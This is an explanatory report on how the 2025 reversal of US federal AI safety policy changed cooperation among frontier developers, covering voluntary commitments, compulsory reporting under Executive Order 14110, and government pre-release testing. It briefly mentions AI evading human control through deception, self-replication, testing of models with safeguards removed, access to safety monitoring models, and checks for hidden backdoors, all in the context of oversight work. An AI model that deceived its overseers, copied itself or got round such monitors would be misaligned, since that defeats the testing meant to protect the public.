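# How the 2025 reversal of US federal AI safety policy affected cooperation among AI developers

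## How the US government supported developer cooperation before 2025

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have also cooperated to some degree on safety, by making common public promises, opening new models to outside testers and exchanging information about dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The US government did much to bring about this cooperation during Joe Biden's presidency. On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump took office and rescinded Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission began the 2025 reversal, a wider change in federal AI policy.

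Before the 2025 reversal, the US government supported cooperation among AI developers in four ways. It brought rival companies together, asked them all to make the same commitment, and publicly credited them for making it. It required companies to report on the largest models. It offered competitors a testing partner to which they could show unreleased products. It also maintained the expectation that binding rules would follow if the industry did not regulate itself.

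Government support can help competing AI developers cooperate. A company that delays a release for safety tests may lose ground to one that does not, and a company that tells a competitor about a weakness in its model gives away confidential information. A government can reduce both disadvantages by making the same request of every company at once, or by receiving the confidential information itself.

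### The White House commitments

The government began bringing AI developers together in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies evidently saw some value in the government as host, because they then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the same eight promises, the 2023 White House commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, after launching its own AI product, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments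 to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI is not among the sixteen.

The companies' first promise in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) was to "red-team" every major new model, which means attacking it on purpose to find its flaws, using both their own staff and independent experts. They would examine whether a model made chemical, biological or radiological weapons easier to develop, whether it could find and exploit security flaws in software, what it could do once connected to tools and physical systems, and whether it could copy itself. They would also examine bias and discrimination.

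The second promise was the most direct commitment to cooperation between rivals. The companies would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would also establish or join a forum to develop common safety standards. The phrase "work toward" is weak, and the text sets no deadline or minimum for what a company must share. The forum commitment is firmer because anyone can check whether a forum exists.

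The third promise was about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property by keeping them in a secure environment, limiting access to employees whose jobs require it, and running a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak them. The other five promises covered rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, reporting publicly on significant new models, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

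The July promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they covered no existing product. Wang and colleagues point out that for the September round, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The change was sensible because a firm like Adobe or Salesforce might never have built a model that the July wording covered.

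On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). Wang and colleagues concluded two years later that the administration had created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it.

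### The Frontier Model Forum and the summits

Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for cooperating on safety. In their joint statement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies said they would spend the first year identifying best practices, coordinating safety research (beginning with a shared public library of tests), and setting up secure channels for companies and governments to exchange information about risks. Membership was open to any company that built and deployed frontier models and showed a strong commitment to their safety. Meta and Amazon joined later.

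The Forum was probably in part a product of White House convening. The founders did not present it as the fulfilment of their second promise, and companies do not set up a joint body in five days, so talks must have started earlier. But the founders' statement and the White House text share whole phrases, and they list the same examples of society's great challenges in nearly the same words and the same order: climate change, "early cancer detection and prevention", and cyber threats. The companies probably negotiated the two documents side by side. The Forum has its own members and charter, however, and no president could dissolve it.

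Britain also brought developers together at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended for the United States. Four major developers agreed there to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

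At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more exact text, the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists most of the American frontier developers, this time including xAI, along with Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. These frameworks set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

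*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets out what a framework must do. A company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explains how it will keep risk below them and what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard can keep risk below the thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

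That last clause went well beyond anything the companies had promised in Washington. Its weak points are that each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach as the science develops, as long as it explains the change publicly.

The signatories of the Seoul text reaffirmed a list of current best practices that matches the eight White House commitments almost item by item. Firms that had not signed the White House commitments, such as Zhipu.ai and Samsung, therefore took on much the same list. The text also gives a role to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. The US government has this role for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Home governments may test models, advise on the thresholds, and receive details too sensitive to publish. All of these roles are qualified by "as appropriate" or similar wording, so the arrangement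 could continue in a weaker form if a home government lost interest.

### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

The earlier measures were voluntary, but Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made some reporting mandatory. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Examples of such tasks were helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met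 the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Since nobody can measure such capabilities before training a model, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could develop a better measure. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum, and longer in practice.

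A company above the line had to tell the government about three matters:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, with the measures it had taken in response.

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to give the government the results of tests they had conducted. Until official guidance existed, this meant in particular tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. The section did not require companies to run any tests, and it gave the government no power to stop a release.

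Much of the rest was guidance. Section 4.1 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write guidelines within 270 days for red-teaming and safe development, with the aim of promoting "consensus industry standards". Developers could choose whether to follow the guidelines.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the compulsory part of his executive order. This 1950 statute lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported in January that the government had used the act to "compel" developers to report safety test results. Some lawyers and economists thought this a misuse. The Mercatus Center,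 a free-market research institute, argued that Congress had written the act for production crises involving tangible goods and that parts of the order exceeded the president's authority under it. The objection has some force, because a power to survey the defence industry is an unusual legal basis for supervising chatbots. The government answered that the armed forces would come to depend on these models and had to know whether they were reliable and secure.

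In practice, the reporting system stayed small. On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed a permanent system. Each quarter, a company would email the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer questions from Commerce. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. Companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

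Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it acknowledged that the threshold for models was higher than all or virtually all models then in use reached. The requirement was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. AGORA's entry for the rule (2024), based on a copy collected in November, still classed it as a proposal.

The reports did little to spread safety knowledge among developers, because the law required the Commerce Department to keep them confidential. They contributed to cooperation indirectly, since every company above the reporting threshold owed the same disclosures to the same office and none had to fear that it alone bore the burden of being candid with the government.

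### The AI Safety Institute as a testing partner

The government created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test companies' models itself, in addition to reading their own test results. The Commerce Department announced the institute during the Bletchley summit, in the same week as the order. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), describes a body that would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and work with sister institutes abroad, starting with Britain's. NIST suited this role because it has more than a century of experience in measurement, sells no AI products and is not a regulator. A developer could therefore show it an unreleased model without handing the model to a competitor or to an agency that could impose a fine.

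NIST gathered a consortium of outside organisations around the institute. It had more than 200 members at its launch in early 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, and NIST later put the figure at more than 280. Each member had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*. The consortium worked on guidelines and measurement methods. Separate agreements covered access to unreleased models.

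The U.S. AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the two memoranda the first of their kind. The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. Its staff would study the models' capabilities and risks with the company and suggest safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. Most of the Bletchley companies had reportedly failed to give Britain this access by the spring. Google, Meta and xAI were not parties to the US agreements.

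The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI could have withheld its next model without breaking any law or contract, and the institute could have declined to test it.

### The expectation of regulation

The administration openly regarded the voluntary commitments as temporary. In July 2023 the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September it called them a bridge to government action. The companies agreed, stating in the text that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. At Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said that the new commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

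Companies that expect regulation have two reasons to cooperate. Good conduct may persuade legislators to write lighter rules, and companies that already share standards can offer them as a model. In Fortune's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) described the new Frontier Model Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby, formed to help shape the coming regulations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the testing agreements also came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California.

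This evidence does not prove that the companies cooperated because they expected regulation. Anthropic had presented itself as a safety-focused company and might have signed without any bill in prospect, and every company had other reasons to want a second opinion on whether its model could help make a weapon. The threat of regulation is the hardest of the four supports to measure because no document records it, and a change of president could weaken it immediately without repealing anything.

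### Law, contract and goodwill

The four kinds of support rested on very different footings, and a new president's power over each differed accordingly.

| Support | Main instruments on 19 January 2025 | Footing | What a president could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | White House and Seoul commitments | Goodwill | Stop hosting and asking; the promises stay with the companies |
| Compulsory reporting | Section 4.2 of the order; the 2024 survey; a proposed rule | Law, by executive order under a statute | Revoke the order and drop the proposal; the statute remains |
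| Testing partner | The institute | Presidential direction, with no statute of its own | Rename, redirect or close it |
| | Memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic | Goodwill in written form | Let them lapse |
| | Consortium agreements | Contract | Change or end them only as their terms allow |
| Expectation of regulation | Official statements; bills and proposals | None | Announce that no federal rules are coming |

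The reporting duty was the only measure that could force a developer to do anything, but it was also among the easiest to remove, because it depended on an executive order that the next president could cancel with a signature. The Defense Production Act would still allow a later administration to send out another survey, but Commerce would no longer be under instruction to do so.

Unlike the order, the companies' commitments to the White House were unenforceable, and the president could not revoke them. Wang and colleagues point out that revoking the order left these commitments in place. By their own terms they would expire when regulation arrived, so a president who opposed regulation would, on paper, prolong them. But companies would have less reason to keep their commitments if the White House stopped asking about them. The first test would come soon, because the Seoul signatories owed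 their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which would open three weeks after the inauguration.

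## What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended and what it left in place

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order was fifty-ninth on the list. In the opening statement of purpose, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI. He gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order and did not replace it that day.

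Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instructions to agencies but does not undo what they have already done. By October 2024, agencies had finished all of the more than one hundred tasks the order set for its first year, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024). Trump therefore told two of his economic and domestic policy advisers to review all actions taken under the 78 revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". He also gave his national security adviser 45 days to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years. This put the status of the US AI Safety Institute in some doubt, because Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI served as its formal charter.

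### Executive Order 14179

Three days later Trump signed a short order on AI, Executive Order 14179, titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not use the word "safety".

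The order directed three presidential advisers, on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security, to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. They were to identify any that were, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. The responsible agency would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until it had done so. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

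The standard for this review gave officials more discretion than the rhetoric suggested. To keep testing whether models could help with biological weapons, they could argue that the work served national security, one of the policy's three stated aims. Keeping guidance on algorithmic discrimination would have been harder to justify.

Lawyers could not say at first how far the review would reach. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth noted in *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025) that companies and agencies had already begun work inspired by the old order, and that it was unclear which of that work should stop. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that finished work would probably stand unless agencies replaced it.

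### What lapsed and what survived

The two January orders affected the instruments of the Biden period very unevenly.

| Instrument | Status after the January orders | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on the largest models | Lapsed | It rested on the revoked order |
| Commerce's survey of January 2024 | Already complete | Companies had sent in their answers |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Never in force | Commerce issued no final version |
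| NIST's voluntary guidelines | Survived, subject to review | Agencies had finished and published them |
| US AI Safety Institute | Survived, subject to review | Commerce had set it up separately |
| Testing memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic | Survived | Neither order mentioned them |
| Consortium agreements | Survived | They were contracts with outside bodies |
| 2023 White House commitments | Survived | The promises belonged to the companies |
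| Seoul commitments | Survived | The promises belonged to the companies |

The IAPP reported that the mandatory submission of safety test results and the rulemaking to make it permanent both stopped on 20 January 2025. Commerce had taken public comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024, which left the outgoing administration little more than three months to finish. Commerce never finalized the rule, so no company ever owed a quarterly report under it.

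The revocation did not legally abolish the AI Safety Institute. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) credited the order with prompting the institute's creation, which might suggest that the institute would end with the order. *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, from the business research group The Conference Board, noted that the government had established the institute separately, but described its future as unclear. The institute kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it had already begun testing models before release, and Commerce renamed it in June 2025.

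Trump could not revoke the commitments that the companies had made to the White House. He could have told the companies that he no longer wanted them kept, but he did not do so in either January order. He also did not ask the companies to reaffirm them.

### Whether any model crossed the reporting threshold

Companies sent safety information to the government under Executive Order 14110. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reported in September 2024 that the Commerce Department had received initial survey responses from major developers and providers of computing power. A month later, the Biden White House said companies had notified the department of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. Neither source named a company or a model, and the companies' reports were confidential.

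It is harder to establish whether any of these reports concerned a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The first such model known to the research group Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 3 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). It was released in February 2025, about a month after the reporting duty ended, so no developer is known to have released a model above the threshold while the duty was in force.

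But the duty covered training as well as release, and xAI trained Grok 3 before the revocation. In early January 2025, Musk announced that the main phase of training was complete and had used ten times as much computing power as Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Grok 2 at 3 × 10^25 operations. Ten times that is 3 × 10^26, three times the threshold. Epoch's direct estimate for Grok 3 is higher, at 4.6 × 10^26.

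xAI almost certainly carried out a training run of the kind the order covered while the order still applied. It is not public whether xAI reported the run to the Commerce Department. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok 3, is a less certain case. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the order's reporting threshold, but rates the estimate as low-precision.

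The red-team results that companies sent to Commerce in 2024 must therefore have concerned mostly smaller models. This was possible because the survey also went to companies that were only planning very large models, and they could describe the tests they had run on earlier models.

The timing of the revocation mattered more than the small number of reports suggests, because Trump ended the reporting duty in the same weeks that the first model crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Commerce lost a system designed for models that were only beginning to appear. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models worldwide would have exceeded the threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though not all of them would be American. The reporting duty has not returned. Trump's order of June 2026 offered developers a voluntary government review before release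 and ruled out mandatory licensing, as Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, after developers and many others had submitted proposals. The plan mainly promoted growth. According to the law firm Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the aims of its first part include removing "onerous" regulation, encouraging models whose weights anyone can download, and speeding up the use of AI in government, above all in the Department of Defense. Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. One sped up permits for large data centres, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* (2025). Another gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create a programme for exporting American AI, according to Akin's *White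 House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

Yet the same first part of the plan called for an "evaluations ecosystem", meaning the people, methods and facilities needed to measure what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it. Elsewhere, the plan acknowledged that the most powerful models might soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It assigned the renamed institute to evaluate frontier models for such risks in partnership with their developers.

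These are largely the same dangers that Biden's order had asked companies to report on. The administration also kept an approach to biological risk that began with that order. Under Biden, federal agencies were to require the researchers they funded to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screened purchases for dangerous sequences. The plan called for a similar requirement, with stronger enforcement.

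The plan narrowed the meaning of safety, which under Biden's policy had covered discrimination, workers' rights and misinformation as well as weapons. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The plan also contained no duty to report. The government wanted developers to help it test for weapons risks, but they did not have to take part.

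The plan was a set of recommendations, and its passages on evaluation did not bind any company. They did settle doubts about the institute's future that dated from January. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* had warned that simply eliminating the main federal body for testing frontier models would create a vacuum and harm both industry and the public. The advocacy group had hoped that the institute, or a successor, would continue, and six months later the administration committed to roughly that outcome.

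### The attempts to block state laws

With no federal rules in prospect, binding US rules on AI were most likely to come from the states. Bloomberg Government noted on the day of the revocation that Colorado and Illinois had already passed laws against algorithmic discrimination. California's legislature had also passed a bill imposing safety requirements on large developers, but the governor vetoed it.

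Republicans in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI in the summer of 2025. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Action Plan, released three weeks later, put milder pressure on states by recommending that agencies that fund AI projects consider whether a state's rules might hinder those projects.

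In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and presented the revocation of Executive Order 14110 as the beginning of a larger effort. The new order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave other agencies until March 2026 to prepare further steps against those laws.

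One of those steps required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides a state law that requires companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". JD Supra's *March 2026* describes the theory that a state may be forcing a developer to deceive its customers when it makes the developer adjust a model's answers to reduce bias. Commentators called the theory untested. Even if courts accepted it, it would fit laws on discrimination much better than laws on catastrophic risk, because requiring a company to publish its safety framework does not change the model's answers.

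The December order's more basic weakness was that a president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and the Senate had just rejected such an act almost unanimously. States could keep legislating, though with a greater risk of being sued.

### The case for the reversal and the replies to it

The administration mainly argued that Biden's order held back innovation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the 2024 Republican platform had promised repeal on this ground and that Trump had called Biden's AI rules heavy-handed. Business groups had made narrower complaints. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the Commerce Department that it had not justified requiring quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones.

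"Paralyze" is hard to defend as a description of the reporting duty. The Commerce Department estimated in its Federal Register notice (2024) that the proposed rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. If it covered 15 companies, the top of the department's estimate, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Most of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 as trained with more than 10^25 operations came out while the order was in force, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1. Nobody can know what developers would have released without the order, but they do not appear to have been paralyzed by it.

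The argument is stronger as a claim about what might have come next. The Biden administration had described its voluntary measures as a step towards binding ones, and a reporting system can grow into a licensing system. The Mercatus Center's objection to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act also had merit, since someone could share every safety concern behind the order and still want Congress to decide the matter.

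Competition with China was the administration's other main reason for revoking the order. A duty that binds only American companies may slow them while Chinese rivals go ahead. But parts of the old system served the same aim. Commerce had justified its proposed rule partly by the need to keep the defence industry internationally competitive, and it wanted to know how companies protected their model weights from theft. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the IAPP that he did not imagine the new administration would want advanced models to reach China either. He also saw a broad resemblance between Biden's order and the AI orders of Trump's first term, which had also referred to safe and trustworthy AI.

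Members of the administration also alleged that large developers used safety to protect their own position. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, the government should ask whom the rules would benefit. In October, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was spreading fear to shape regulation to its own advantage.

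Economists have long known that a large firm can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a small one cannot, but this is mostly not a valid objection to Executive Order 14110. The order's threshold exempted small companies by design, and Commerce described every company that might exceed it as a well-resourced technology company. The objection applies more to the voluntary side of the old policy, where a few leading developers helped to write standards that later laws might have imposed on everyone. Revoking the order did not change this, because the voluntary commitments and the Frontier Model Forum remained.

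Critics of the reversal worried most about how it would affect companies' behaviour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, expected it to embolden companies to pause safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes abroad. He told the IAPP that the industry had long asked for lighter regulation while arguing it could adopt good practices voluntarily. He said the country was now in a "live experiment" on whether this was true.

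The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended compulsory reporting by AI developers to the federal government but left the AI Safety Institute in place, and US states and Europe could still write their own rules. If companies kept cooperating, the reason could be either goodwill or these remaining pressures, so the revocation is a poor test of whether goodwill alone is enough.

### A developer's position on 21 January 2025

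After the revocation, a company planning a very large training run no longer had to report it to the Commerce Department. The company saved some staff time but, more importantly, lost the assurance that its competitors were making the same disclosures. It could still share its test results with the government voluntarily. A safety team that wanted a record of dangerous capabilities could no longer argue that federal law required one.

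A binding federal safety law had also become much less likely for at least four years, so the company had less to gain from trying to shape one through good conduct. That same day, Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to build AI infrastructure at an initial cost of $100 billion. A developer that wanted the administration's help with power supplies and building permits had reason to talk about American leadership and less reason to talk about risk.

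The revocation left much of an AI developer's situation unchanged. Biden's order had not required tests or let the government stop a release, so revoking it did not make testing cheaper or launches faster. A company whose model helped someone carry out an attack would still face lawsuits and public anger. Corporate customers still wanted reliable products, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect in August 2025.

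The revocation affected developers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their testing memoranda, Google and Meta had only the White House commitments, and xAI had neither. Once the reporting duty lapsed, xAI, the only company known to have trained a model above the threshold, had no formal safety tie to the US government. Its only joint pledge to governments was the one it had made at Seoul.

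## Government testing of models after the AI Safety Institute was refocused

The US AI Safety Institute continued under the new president with a new name and a narrower set of tasks. Developers kept cooperating with government testers, and by May 2026 more companies had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to submit models to the institute. The more serious strains came in autumn 2026, over which governments could test American models first and whom the American testers answered to.

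### How voluntary testing works

A company first signs a voluntary testing agreement, then gives government testers access to a model, ideally before its public release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and testers cannot tell from a refusal how much the model would help someone who got around its safeguards.

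Some companies give government testers much more than the model. In 2025 OpenAI gave British testers unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, internal guidance on its safety policies and access to its internal safety monitoring models, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Testers who know how a defence works can usually find its weak points faster than an attacker who has to guess.

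The tests measure how capable a model is at dangerous tasks and how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026, for example, American and British testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network. The task had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the scores probably overstate what these models could do against a well-guarded company.

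The testers then report their findings to the developer and suggest improvements. They can also publish results, as the American and British institutes did in December 2024 with NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, but they do not have to.

After government testing, the developer decides whether to release the model. Officials were reviewing models without blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A company could release a model immediately after officials warned that it was unusually helpful to attackers. That would be reckless, because officials would have a record of their warning, but it would not break the agreement.

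Each of these agreements is between one company and the government. If testers find a weakness in one company's model, its competitors learn of it only if someone publishes it or the testers look for the same weakness in the next model they receive. How far testing spreads safety knowledge through the industry therefore depends on how many companies' models the testers can examine and how freely they can discuss what they find.

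### Departures and cuts in early 2025

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. The institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were recent hires, so observers feared that it would lose much of its technical team. In early March, NIST made its first dismissals, of about 70 people across the agency. The institute kept enough testers to continue its work with OpenAI and Anthropic through the summer.

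In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium. The earlier agreement had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills members might contribute. The new version reportedly dropped all three and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", a phrase that also appears in Executive Order 14179. The consortium did not handle access to unreleased models, so the new wording had little direct effect on testing. But researchers could infer from it which subjects the administration wanted them to avoid.

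### The new name and the new tasks

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US Department of Commerce described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, although the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

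Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His group had campaigned for the institute's survival and had reason to present the news favorably, but he was right about the testing of dangerous capabilities, which continued.

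The table below compares the two mandates. The old aims come mainly from Nextgov's summary of Elizabeth Kelly's March 2024 account and from the work Biden's order gave to NIST. The new tasks come from NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That page uses the body's second new name, acquired in 2026, but its tasks closely match those Lutnick announced in June 2025.

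| Subject | AI Safety Institute | The centre since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Purpose of testing | Reduce the risks of advanced models | Find national security risks and compare US systems with those of adversaries |
| Risks in focus | Broad | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidelines | Safe development and red-teaming | Security of AI systems; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
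| AI-generated content | Watermarks to separate synthetic from real | No task listed |
| Foreign models | Not a main aim | Look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries | Work with allies on a level playing field for companies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure US dominance of standards |

The centre kept the old institute's most important function for developers, which was testing their models under voluntary agreements. Its work abroad changed most. The old institute had tried to agree on methods with other governments, and the centre now also has to argue against those governments' rules. British or European officials might reasonably be unsure which of the two its staff have come to do.

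The centre's stated priorities later moved further from safety. In a March 2026 presentation, its chief of staff listed five areas of focus (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment clearly matches the old institute's work. However, the list is weak evidence of how the technical staff spent their time, and the centre was testing models throughout this period.

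### What the narrower mandate left out

The focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks left out several subjects that earlier federal policy had covered. The companies had promised the Biden White House that their tests would examine bias and discrimination, and Kelly had wanted the institute to work on telling synthetic content from real. Neither subject is on the centre's list, nor are misinformation or the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users.

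There is a good case for this choice, because a small team cannot test for everything and is most useful where companies know least. A developer can study bias with its own staff, but it cannot easily find out what intelligence agencies know about weapons programmes. Microsoft argued in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that national security testing has to involve governments because they alone hold some of the necessary expertise. Discrimination is also already illegal in many settings, and courts and state regulators can deal with it after the fact.

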